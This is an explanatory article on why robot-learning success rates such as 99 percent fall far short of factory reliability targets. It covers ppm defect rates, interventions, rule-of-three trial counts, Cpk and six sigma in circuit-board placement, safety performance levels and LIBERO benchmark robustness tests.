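# Robot benchmark success rates and the reliability factories require

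## What 99 percent success means in a factory

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's control program on examples or by trial and error instead of writing out each motion by hand. The trained program, called a policy, turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. Researchers test a policy by having it attempt a task repeatedly, in simulation or on a real robot. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that meet a stated completion test. Some papers and companies now report success rates of 99 or 100 percent.

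Factories count failures or defects per million attempts or units, expressed as parts per million (ppm), and they count how often a line stops. A robot with a 99 percent success rate fails at 10,000 ppm, while the target for a production step may be 10 ppm or 1 ppm. In *It's Time for the Robotics Industry to "Prove it"*, Erik Nieves (2026), who runs the robot company Plus One Robotics, lists what operations managers ask of any other capital equipment. His list does not include success rate, but it does include validated uptime, consistent cycle times, mean time between failures, mean time to repair and process capability across a range of inputs.

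Converting between a benchmark success rate and a factory reliability figure requires knowing what counts as a failure, how many attempts the robot makes per unit and per hour, and how many trials the percentage is based on.

### Defects, stoppages and escapes

A success rate counts all failures alike, but failures on a production line differ widely in cost. In a stoppage, the robot drops a part or jams, and the station makes nothing until someone or something clears the problem. A defect is a faulty unit that leaves the station. An escape is a defect that passes every check and reaches the next process or the customer. Stoppages are expensive, but people notice them at once, whereas an escape may surface weeks later in someone else's plant.

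*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, that used an existing VLA further trained on 2,535 recorded episodes of one packing job. The robot had to pick a transparent accessory bag from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package beside the product, low enough for the package to close flat. The final success rates were lower than the team had hoped. In 65 percent of the failed episodes, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23 percent the robot grasped more than one bag, and in 15 percent it grasped a bag badly or not at all (an episode could contain several errors).

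A missed grasp, a misplaced cable and an extra bag all lower the success rate by the same amount, but their consequences in production would differ. The missed grasp costs time. A cable lying on top of the product is a defect, but the next station would probably find it because the lid would not close. If a second bag slid into the cavity and the lid closed over it, the defect would be an escape, meaning it would reach the customer, who would find it.

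Papers also differ in what they count as success. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Ninety-eight of them state a success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. For a grasp, one paper requires the robot to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that 90 percent success with retries is not the same as 90 percent at the first attempt, and that checking the result and trying again can push the rate of uncorrected failures far below the rate of first-attempt failures.

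When a robot cannot clear a failure, a person must also step in to correct or restart it, which is called an intervention. Mean time between interventions (MTBI) is operating time divided by the number of interventions. Most laboratory evaluations omit MTBI because a researcher resets the scene after every attempt anyway. In Erlangen the team took the bag away at the end of each episode, whether or not the robot had packed it. On a night shift, nobody is there to help unless the factory pays someone. Thomas Brown, an engineering director at the contract manufacturer Jabil, asked Buntz (2026), in *The 2 a.m. problem*, "what happens when a robot breaks down at 2:00 a.m.?"

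### How failures compound along a line

Takt time is the time available per unit if a production line is to meet its planned output. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Takt Time*, a factory that works 480 minutes a day to meet a daily demand for 240 widgets has a takt of two minutes. If it had to make 379 units in the same time, the takt would be 76 seconds.

A robot with a 99 percent success rate at one station on that line would fail about four times in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles. The probability of a shift with no failures is 0.99^379, or roughly 2 percent, which is about one shift in 45. At a failure rate of 10 ppm, the same station would fail about once in 264 shifts.

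Now give the line 50 such stations in series. A unit gets through untouched only if all 50 operations succeed, and if the failures are independent of one another the probabilities multiply:

0.99^50 = 0.605

So 60.5 percent of units pass without a failure anywhere, and nearly four in ten need a repair, a second try or a person's attention at some point. The same arithmetic applies to one robot performing a long procedure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph that shares its title with the survey by Gao and colleagues, calculates that a sequence of 50 steps, each with a 98 percent success rate, succeeds 36 percent of the time. Reducing the success rate of each step from 99 to 98 percent therefore lowers the success rate of the whole sequence by about 24 points.

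By the same formula, for 99 percent of units to pass through 50 stations without intervention, each station can fail on only about 200 of every million units (200 ppm). That is one-fiftieth the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

The 60.5 percent figure assumes that failures at different stations are independent, but failures on real lines are not fully independent. If a warped housing causes trouble at every station it visits, the failures fall on fewer units and more of the others pass. The share of units that pass could be as high as 99 percent, if the failures overlapped completely, or as low as 50 percent, if no unit failed twice.

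Delays also add up across stations. Fifty stations at 99 percent produce about 190 failures in a shift, or one every two and a half minutes. Suppose there are no buffers between stations, so each failure stops the whole line, and each takes one minute to clear. The average time per unit then rises from 76 seconds to 106, and the line makes about 272 units in the shift instead of 379. Nobody would build such a line, but the example shows why a plant manager considers 99 percent a problem when a researcher considers it a strong result.

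### Per attempt, per unit, per hour

The success rate is measured per attempt, but a customer cares about failures per unit, and a shift supervisor cares about failures per hour. These rates can differ widely for the same robot.

If every failure needs a person, the 99 percent robot making one insertion per unit every 76 seconds fails on 10,000 units per million and needs help about every two hours and seven minutes. If each unit has five connectors to insert in the same 76 seconds, the success rate per attempt is still 99 percent, but 4.9 percent of units (49,000 ppm) have at least one failed insertion, and the robot needs help every 25 minutes. A slower robot can need help less often but fail on more units. One that attempts a single long task every ten minutes and fails 5 percent of the time needs help only once every three hours and 20 minutes, but it fails on five times as many units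 per million as the robot with one insertion.

If each failure leads to one intervention, the mean time between interventions (MTBI) is roughly the cycle time divided by the failure rate per attempt. Speeding up a robot without lowering its failure rate therefore shortens the time between interventions.

Measurements show the same effect. Tommoro Robotics tests its VLA in continuous one-hour runs and reports tasks per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI). It counts an intervention when the robot exceeds a task's time limit or an operator aborts the run. *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot doing a logistics job completed 124 tasks in an hour, with a success rate of 82.7 percent and an MTBI of 137 seconds. That success rate implies about 150 attempts and 26 failures, and 26 interventions in an hour is about one every 137 seconds, so a person would have to stand next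 to the robot. In simulation, the company's model completed nearly five times as many tasks per hour as the rival model π0.5 (573 against 121) and succeeded on more of its attempts (78.5 percent against 47.8), but it needed help almost as often, with an MTBI of 39 seconds against 31.

For deployed machines, the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes reporting five measures separately: task success over all attempted tasks, valid outputs per scheduled hour, interventions per scheduled hour (with the operator minutes they take), downtime, and recovery time. It also wants aborted attempts recorded. Leaving out runs that an operator cut short can easily raise the reported success rate from 95 to 99 percent.

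### How many clean trials a claim needs

A robot that completes a task many times without failing has an observed success rate of 100 percent, but this does not prove that it will never fail. The useful measure is the upper confidence bound on its failure rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, here 95 percent.

Call the true failure rate p. One attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. At some value of p, a clean run of n attempts would happen only one time in 20:

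(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Any failure rate above that value would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time, so the test rules it out at 95 percent confidence. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out failure rates above p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and call it very accurate for large n. Industry has its own procedure for samples in which inspectors find nothing wrong, given in the standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), so factories would not find this reasoning unusual or unfair to robots.

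The table applies the formula to runs of different lengths. The last column assumes one robot working around the clock at 76 seconds per cycle.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible (95 percent confidence) | In ppm | Time at 76 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 451,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 | 13 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 | 25 minutes |
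| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 63 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 | 6.3 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.6 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 | 26 days |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 | 264 days |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | 1 | 7.2 years |

Showing a 99 percent success rate takes most of a working day. Showing a failure rate of 10 ppm takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and 1 ppm takes about 3 million. Those 3 million trials would take 7.2 years of nonstop testing, or more than 21 years at one eight-hour shift a day.

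These counts are the minimum, since they assume no failures. One failure raises the number of trials needed to support a claim of 99 percent from 299 to about 470. A result of 99 successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7 percent. A robot must also be much better than 99 percent reliable to have a fair chance of passing the 299-trial test. With a true failure rate of 1 percent, it will pass only one time in 20, compared with about three times in four at a rate of 0.1 percent.

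Published evaluations use trial counts near the top of the table. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that give a number of real-robot trials for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Nineteen papers that ran a real robot do not report the number of trials. Evaluations on industrial tasks also use few trials. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) covers control unit assembly, fixture insertion, kitting and wire-harness routing, with 20 rollouts per method on each of the first three tasks and 18 on the last. *OpenHLM* (2026) tests a humanoid that walks and handles objects, with only five rollouts per task because researchers must reset both the scene and the robot each time. Five successes in five rollouts cannot rule out a failure rate of 40 percent.

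Several papers report the uncertainty in their success rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) includes a table of 95 percent intervals for ten trials, in which 10 out of 10 is compatible with true success rates from 72 to 100 percent, and 9 out of 10 with rates from 60 to 98 percent. (The 72 differs slightly from the 74 implied by the table above because the interval is two-sided and uses a different approximation.) *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates that with ten episodes per task, the margin of error near a 90 percent success rate is about 19 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task.

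Trials are easier to run in simulation, so evaluations there include more of them. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) averages its scores over 500 episodes for each ten-task suite of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Even a perfect score over 500 episodes would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6 percent, or 6,000 ppm, and that rate would apply only to the simulated robot.

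Most of these experiments are meant to compare one method with another, and the researchers do not claim production reliability. Small samples are weak for comparisons too. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60 percent policy from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials of each, at the usual settings for statistical error. Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed by letting researchers stop as soon as the evidence suffices. These samples are still far too small to measure failure rates of a few ppm. An evaluation of 10 to 50 rollouts can expose a poor policy, but it cannot reliably distinguish a robot that fails at 1 ppm from one that fails at 10,000 ppm. The first would succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts almost every time, and the second would do so about 60 percent of the time.

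### What the formula assumes

The bound holds if the trials are independent and conditions stay the same during the test and in later use. Both assumptions are doubtful for robot trials.

Attempts are independent when the outcome of one carries no information about the next. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies, makes episodes independent by drawing a new random starting state and new random disturbances for each one. Attempts in a physical test cell aren't guaranteed to be independent, because three hundred attempts in one afternoon share the same gripper pads, the same camera position and often the same tray of parts. If the robot fails only on parts from a supplier that delivers once a month, the whole afternoon is close to a single trial for that kind of failure. Gao and colleagues warn that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can correlate robot trials,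 and they recommend resampling whole runs or sites when estimating uncertainty, instead of treating each attempt as independent.

Spreading a small test over several conditions does not solve this problem. In the industrial manipulation experiments above, the 20 rollouts per task cover five variations of object position and orientation, with four rollouts each. This design is sensible for comparing methods, but four successes in four attempts at one variation are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

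The assumption of unchanged conditions fails because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it operates. Nieves gives the examples of damaged packaging, irregular case packs and lighting that changes between work shifts. He compares robot demonstrations to a capability study that a factory runs on "golden samples" rather than on what the line produces over a full quarter. The robot also changes as its pads wear, a camera mount moves or a motor warms up. Its own work can cause distribution shift too. Tommoro Robotics found that models with high single-trial success deteriorated quickly when they had to repeat a task without resets, probably because each cycle left the objects in a slightly different place from where the training examples began.

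Many of these conditions belong to the long tail, the many kinds of failure that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining failure rate. A dented carton or a misaligned label may turn up once in several thousand units. A test of 50 units will probably include neither, and certainly won't if the tester selects only good parts. The long tail hardly matters at a 99 percent success rate, where common errors cause most failures, but it accounts for nearly all failures at a failure rate of 10 ppm. A test for 10 ppm must therefore include these rare conditions in about the proportion in which they will occur in the factory.

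Using more robots takes less time. A hundred of them could run 3 million cycles in about 26 days, and factories get their ppm figures largely by counting what they produce (or, for steady processes, by estimating them from measurements through capability indices). But pooling the results assumes that the robots are alike. The Shanghai AI Laboratory cautions that a better average across a fleet can hide a worse result on one version of the gripper, and it ties test evidence to an exact configuration of model weights, controller settings, firmware and calibration. A change to any of these may invalidate the earlier evidence.

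This may be the hardest condition for learned policies to meet, because they improve through retraining. In Erlangen, Zhu and colleagues collected data in three rounds over about two weeks and retrained the policy after each. At one trial every 76 seconds, two weeks of nonstop testing would have allowed about 16,000 attempts with a single frozen policy. If all of them had succeeded, that would have been enough to show a failure rate of at most about 190 ppm.

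## Machines that work at parts per million

Some factory machines already fail so rarely that two weeks of nonstop trials could not show that a robot matches their failure rate. One well-documented example is the placement machine, which puts resistors, capacitors and chips onto circuit boards.

### How a placement machine works

A surface-mount line, the usual equipment for assembling circuit boards, works in three main steps. A printer pushes solder paste through a stencil onto the board's metal pads, placement machines press components into the wet paste, and an oven melts the paste to form the joints. Most components arrive in pockets on a reel of tape. A feeder advances the tape one pocket at a time, so the next part always lies in nearly the same place and the same way up.

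Veiga, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Route to Optimize Placement Equipment Kinematics by Coupling Capacitive Accelerometers*, describe the cycle of a Panasonic placement machine they studied with Bosch. Each nozzle on the machine's head picks up one component by vacuum, and the head carries the components to a camera. The machine rejects any component that sits badly on its nozzle. In their tests, when a nozzle arrived empty, the machine tried twice more with the next component of the same type. Another camera on such machines typically reads reference marks on the board, and the machine corrects for small errors in the position of both board and part, so a component a quarter of a millimetre off centre on the nozzle can still land in the right place.

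Yamaha's *YRM20* brochure gives a speed of 115,000 components an hour under the company's own optimized conditions. At that speed, the 3 million failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate of 1 ppm would take about 26 hours instead of seven years.

Picking is much less reliable than placing. In Circuitnet's *Pick Performance for SMT Placement Machines* (2013), Scott Wischoffer of the machine maker Fuji puts a world-class pick-up rate at 99.95 percent or better, which allows 500 failed picks per million. In Circuits Assembly's *Component Placement*, Sjef van Gastel of the machine maker Assembléon gives the placement benchmark as 5 defects per million. Factories can tolerate a hundred times as many failed picks because the camera detects them before they reach the board, and another try uses only one cheap component and a moment of machine time.

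A sales manager on the same Circuitnet panel described a demonstration in which a machine picked and placed 10,000 LEDs without an error. By the rule of three, that result rules out only failure rates above about 300 ppm, so makers of placement machines need a different kind of evidence for their accuracy claims.

### Measuring the error instead of counting failures

Placement-machine makers used to test their products under conditions they chose themselves, so their results were hard to compare. In 2002 IPC, the electronics industry's standards association, published a common test, IPC-9850, which it revised in 2011. The machine places standard components onto a sticky glass panel while running at its stated speed, because accuracy and speed depend on each other. Circuits Assembly's *Understanding IPC-9850*, also by van Gastel, explains that the components are glass dummies that an optical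 instrument can measure when lit from behind. A panel may hold 400 small capacitors, for example.

The instrument records each component's error in two directions and in rotation. The standard combines these into the error at the tip of the outermost lead, because a slight rotation moves the corner of a large chip much farther than its centre. Each placement is therefore scored as a distance in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), whereas a robot benchmark would record only success or failure.

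Engineers compare those distances with the tolerance, the range of positions they will accept, through a capability index called Cpk:

Cpk = (distance from the mean to the nearer tolerance limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose 100 test placements land on average 5 micrometres to the right of the target, with a standard deviation of 14 micrometres, and the tolerance is 75 micrometres either way. The nearer limit is then 70 micrometres, or five standard deviations, from the mean, and Cpk is 70 / 42, or 1.67. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 0.29 placements per million will fall beyond that limit.

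The table gives failure rates for a normally distributed process centred on its target and for the same process after its mean has drifted by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Cpk when centred | Distance to each limit, in standard deviations | Outside tolerance, centred | Outside tolerance after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3 | 2,700 ppm | 66,800 ppm |
| 1.33 | 4 | 63 ppm | 6,200 ppm |
| 1.67 | 5 | 0.57 ppm | 233 ppm |
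| 2.00 | 6 | 0.002 ppm | 3.4 ppm |

A Cpk figure means little without its tolerance. Yamaha specifies the YRM20 at ±25 micrometres with a Cpk of at least 1.0, which would allow up to 2,700 placements per million outside that tolerance. For a component that can tolerate 50 micrometres, the same machine would have a Cpk of at least 2.0. The Circuits Assembly guide reports 100 to several thousand rejects per million in acceptance tests on machines that do much better in production, because production limits are usually wider.

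### Six sigma and the assumed drift

The last row of the table is the origin of the phrase "six sigma", the name of the quality programme that Motorola developed in the 1980s. Sigma is the symbol for the standard deviation, and a six sigma process has its tolerance limits six standard deviations from the target. If the process stayed centred, it would produce about two defects per billion. The advertised figure is 3.4 per million because the programme allows for the mean to drift by up to 1.5 standard deviations over the long run. That drift would leave 4.5 standard deviations between the mean and the nearer limit, and 3.4 millionths of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

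The 1.5-sigma shift is a convention, and a particular process may drift by more or less. In the table, the shift raises the defect rate of a process at Cpk 1.33 from 63 ppm to 6,200 ppm, though the parts would look much the same to a casual observer.

Placement machines drift. The Circuits Assembly guide attributes some of their error to wear and to thermal expansion, which can shift every placement in the same direction. Factories use control charts to detect drift. In an example from Jonsson's *On-site Capability Measurement*, an operator measures four parts every hour, plots their average and standard deviation, and investigates if the average is more than three standard errors from the expected value. A stable process sets off a false alarm about once in 370 hours, while a drift of 1.5 standard deviations sets off the alarm at about every second sample, so the operator would usually notice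 it within a few hours.

### Why a hundred parts can be enough

The worst of the 100 placements in the example above would typically land about 40 micrometres from the target, well within the 75-micrometre tolerance limit. If the tester had recorded only pass or fail, the result would be 100 passes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent, or 30,000 ppm.

The measured distances support a much stronger claim because they show by how much each part passed. A hundred distances are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation fairly well. Assuming a normal distribution, we can then calculate the failure rate, even if failures lie far outside the range of the sample. The estimate is still uncertain. With 100 parts and a measured Cpk of 1.67, the true value could be as low as about 1.47 at 95 percent confidence, which corresponds to roughly 11 ppm. That is more than 2,000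 times lower than the bound from 100 passes.

Robot evaluations usually don't record how close a success came to failure. A robot that tucks a bag into a carton with a millimetre to spare gets the same score as one that leaves five centimetres, although the first is probably much closer to failing. Researchers have begun to look for continuous margins for learned policies, but testers cannot extrapolate from scores of 1 or 0 alone, so they have to keep running trials until failures appear.

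Even with measured distances, the extrapolation works only if the errors come from one well-behaved distribution. A learned policy might place a part within a millimetre 999 times and then reach for the wrong object on the thousandth attempt, a failure that could not be predicted from the first 999 distances.

### Where the normal curve fails

Jonsson, who worked for the placement-machine maker MYDATA, lists three conditions for using Cpk: the process is stable, its results follow a normal distribution, and each result is independent of the others. There is good reason to expect a roughly normal distribution near the mean, since the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards one, but much less reason to expect it far from the mean. Jonsson writes of the two-per-billion figure that "no process has an outcome that is normally distributed that far out".

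A sample of 100 parts contains almost none that are more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a claim about what happens at five or six standard deviations is extrapolated from the middle of the curve. If debris on a nozzle makes one placement in 10,000 go badly wrong, that adds 100 ppm to the failure rate, whatever the Cpk, and a sample of 100 parts would miss it 99 times out of 100.

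Placement accuracy can also change with conditions. In *Statistical Analysis for Component Shift in Pick and Place Process*, Cao, Parviziomran and colleagues (2020) placed six types of component on a laboratory line, with 33 combinations of settings and 20 placements at each. They varied the position and volume of the solder paste, the angle of the part and the placement pressure, including combinations that rarely occur in practice. For a capacitor 1 millimetre long and half a millimetre wide, the paper gives detailed results for five of the settings. The average sideways shift ranged from 16 micrometres in one direction to 6 in the other, and the standard deviation ranged from 10 to 23 micrometres.

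With a tolerance of ±75 micrometres, one of those settings would have a Cpk of about 2.2, which implies a negligible defect rate, and another would have a Cpk of about 0.9, which implies more than 3,000 ppm on the same line with the same type of component. Twenty placements are too few to trust either figure, and both include the inspection machine's error, but an engineer who had tested only the better setting would have had no warning of the worse one. Cao and colleagues also removed outliers before modelling the causes of the shifts, which is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but those placements matter most to a ppm claim.

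Several kinds of failure don't show up in position data. For example, a wrong component can sit exactly in the centre of its pads. An article by van Gastel on the sources of defects includes parts from a wrongly loaded reel, diodes reversed by a programming error, and components cracked by the machine pressing too hard.

### What the lines actually count

Because of these failures, manufacturers also count defects, and the counts are well above what the best capability figures would predict. Circuits Assembly's article on component placement reports around 25 defects per million for placement machines across the industry, with the worst at 50 or more. It gives a typical range of 50 to 100 per million components for whole lines, including printing and soldering. It also reports a steady rate of about 25 per million at the Czech plant of the car electronics maker Alps Electric, which places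 1 to 2 billion components a year. That would be 25,000 to 50,000 defects a year, enough to measure the rate precisely without assuming any distribution. Van Gastel's employer sold a type of machine that he credits with lower defect rates than its rivals, so his comparisons between machine types deserve some caution.

An industry project described in Circuits Assembly's *DPMO Analysis Implementation* pooled data on more than 335,000 boards from several manufacturers and found between 7 and 150 defects per million opportunities. Optimum Design's *What's 'World Class' for Solder Joint DPMO?* gives higher figures, with 300 to 500 as the usual range for an automated line and 50 as world class. Even the highest of these figures is a twentieth of the 10,000 failures per million attempts of a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

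Counting defects per million opportunities (DPMO) makes a failure rate look much lower than counting defective boards. A resistor counts as four opportunities, one each for the part, its position and its two solder joints. Van Gastel gives the example of a line that makes 540,000 boards a year, with 7,012 opportunities per board and 15,000 defects in total. That is 4 defects per million opportunities, but about 2.7 percent of the boards have at least one defect, which is 27,000 ppm for a customer who counts boards. A robot's failure rate could also look much lower if its maker reported failures per finger movement.

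The counts also depend on how many defects inspection finds. IPC's rules for calculating DPMO assume that inspectors find every defect, but in research by Nokia and the University of Oulu, cited in the article on component placement, most inspection technologies found about 90 percent. At that rate, on a line with 25 defects per million components, two or three per million would escape to the next stage, where by the industry's rule of thumb each costs ten times as much to fix.

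### What car makers' suppliers have to show

Customers in the car industry write defect limits into their supply terms. Astemo's *Quality Assurance Supplier Manual* (2026), which covers parts delivered to its operations in the Americas, requires "zero defect material (0 PPM)". To win approval for a new part, a supplier must normally make at least 300 parts in a run lasting between one hour and one shift, using the tooling, materials and cycle times of regular production. It must also submit a capability study for every critical dimension.

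Three hundred good parts show only that the defect rate is probably below 1 percent. A capability study provides stronger evidence because it uses measurements. In SupplyOn's *Sampling Requirements Form* (2017), the customer asks for a Cpk of at least 1.67 on 125 parts, taken as 25 samples of five. For the machine alone, the customer asks for the same value on at least 50 consecutive parts and recommends 100.

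The tool maker Hilti asks suppliers for evidence of process capability in stages. A short-term study needs 50 parts and a preliminary process study needs 100. The long-term study needs 125, which the supplier must collect over a period long enough for every influence on the process to take effect, normally 20 production days. The additional evidence comes from this longer period, during which tools wear, operators change and new batches of material arrive.

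Approval covers the process as it was when approved. Astemo requires suppliers to give notice and resubmit parts after they change the process, move to another plant or leave the tooling idle for a year, unless Astemo waives the requirement. Retraining a policy that assembles such a part would presumably count as a process change and require new approval.

### Robot arms and the cells around them

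ISO 9283 is the international standard for measuring the performance of conventional industrial arms. In its tests, an arm under load moves repeatedly to the same positions, typically 30 times to each of five points. Accuracy is the distance between the commanded position and the average position the arm reaches. Repeatability is how tightly the positions it reaches cluster around that average, calculated as their mean distance from the average plus three standard deviations. Accuracy and repeatability correspond to the offset and the spread in Cpk.

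An arm can be repeatable without being accurate, so engineers often guide it by hand to the exact spot and store that position. The repeatability test measures only the arm's motion. An arm that returns to within a few hundredths of a millimetre of that position will still miss a part that has slid two centimetres along the conveyor.

ANSI/RIA R15.05-3, *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992), describes a reliability acceptance test for new or rebuilt robots. It includes a 24-hour test that moves the axes individually and a 48-hour test that moves them together. The aim is to catch "infant mortality" failures before the robot leaves the manufacturer. These failures come from faulty components and assembly errors that show up early in a machine's life.

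A 72-hour test without a failure would be weak evidence of long-term reliability. If failures arrived at a constant rate, it would show only that the mean time between failures is probably more than 24 hours. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that manufacturers claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours. Figures that large have to come from data on components and on large numbers of robots in service.

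A production cell contains conveyors, sensors, grippers and fixtures as well as the robot arm. Sickler, whose company sold monitoring software for robot cells, cites data from more than 400 factories in a paper in the *International Journal of Performability Engineering*. The average cell was working 88 percent of the time and ran for 87 minutes between failures, which implies stops of about 12 minutes each. Something other than the robot, such as a conveyor, a sensor or a paint gun, caused 80 percent of the failures.

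Sickler writes that a quarter of the robot problems were outright breakages. If these are shares of stops, a robot would break about every 29 operating hours, far more often than the makers' figure of every 40,000. They may be shares of downtime instead, or "broke" may include minor faults.

By these rough figures, a 99 percent robot with a 76-second cycle would stop about every two hours, less often than the average cell in this survey. Factories evidently tolerate stoppages at rates they would never accept for defects. But the robot's stops would come on top of the others, so a cell that already fails every 87 minutes would fail about every 52 with the robot added.

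### Safety uses a different unit

R15.05-3 states that it is not a safety standard, and no quality figure can substitute for one. A quality failure spoils a part or stops the line. In safety engineering, a dangerous failure leaves a protective function unable to work, for example when a gate switch no longer stops the arm as someone walks in.

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, rates safety functions on five performance levels, from a to e, by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper end, that is one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate the probability from component failure rates, the redundancy in the circuit and the share of faults that the system detects automatically.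 ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for individual safety functions, and its 2025 edition states them more explicitly than the previous one.

A robot that attempted its task every 76 seconds and failed once in a million attempts would fail about 47 times per million hours. This would be an excellent quality record, but the rate is 47 times the upper limit for level d. Most of those failures, such as dropping a connector, would not be dangerous. But nobody could certify a policy as a safety function based on its success rate, so integrators use a separate safety-rated controller for protective stops, which can halt the arm whatever the policy commands.

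## LIBERO: high benchmark scores that fall when conditions change

IPC's placement test fixes the speed, the components and the panel, so buyers can compare machines from different makers. Robot-learning researchers also have a common test, a set of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO. The best policies now succeed in about 98 percent of LIBERO rollouts. When researchers moved the camera, shifted the objects or added a conveyor, similar policies often did far worse, and some never succeeded.

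### How LIBERO works

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated household tasks to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and ideally keeps its earlier skills. For each task, people steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations, which a policy learns to imitate.

The tasks come in groups called suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must pick the right one of two identical bowls by location. Each task in the Object suite has a different object to pick up, and the Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places but changes what the robot should do with them. These three suites have ten tasks each, and researchers usually add ten longer tasks, known as Long, for a total of 40.

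The success test is a logical statement about the simulated scene, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". The program checks the statement as the robot moves and ends the rollout as soon as it becomes true. No person has to judge the result, so a laboratory can easily run thousands of rollouts. But a rollout still counts as a success if the bowl would have slid off the plate a second later, or if the robot knocked over everything else on the table before placing it.

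### Scores near the ceiling

VLA researchers now mostly ignore the lifelong-learning part and instead train a policy on the demonstrations and test it on the same tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one such policy, ABot-M0, succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 rollouts (96.75 percent), including all 500 on Object and 460 of 500 on Long. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 97.6 percent for its own method, compared with 72 to 75 percent for two older policies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 percent and puts the best published result at 98.6 percent.

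If each of those last two policies had 2,000 rollouts, they would differ by eight successes, or about one standard error. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large. This is called benchmark saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates better policies from worse ones. Policies that saturate a benchmark can still be far less reliable than factories require, since a 98.6 percent success rate means 14,000 failures per million attempts.

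A policy could also score well on LIBERO without general skill, by memorising 40 movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a viewer to notice.

### Moving the objects, the camera and the words

To check for memorisation, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' colour, texture and size, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They ran 50 rollouts per task on three VLAs, the open-source OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Models that scored above 90 percent on LIBERO fell to nearly zero when the objects moved or the task changed slightly, though π0.5 still succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts on Goal with the objects moved, where the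 other two scored zero. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units (in the simulator's coordinates) from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

The failures look like memorisation. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. The arm made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". A placement machine, by contrast, detects when its nozzle has failed to pick up a part and tries again.

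Later papers that use LIBERO-PRO give a separate score for each suite and each kind of change, so a reader can see whether a policy succeeds with new wording but fails when objects move. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), each score comes from 200 rollouts.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies against seven kinds of change, one kind at a time. The table shows success rates, in percent, for three of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a refined version of OpenVLA, and UniVLA is another VLA.

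| What changed | How | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original LIBERO | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, swung around the scene, or tilted by 2 to 10 degrees | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction | Longer, more indirect or harder to reason through | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
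| Background | New textures on walls and table | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | Extra objects added, or the target moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

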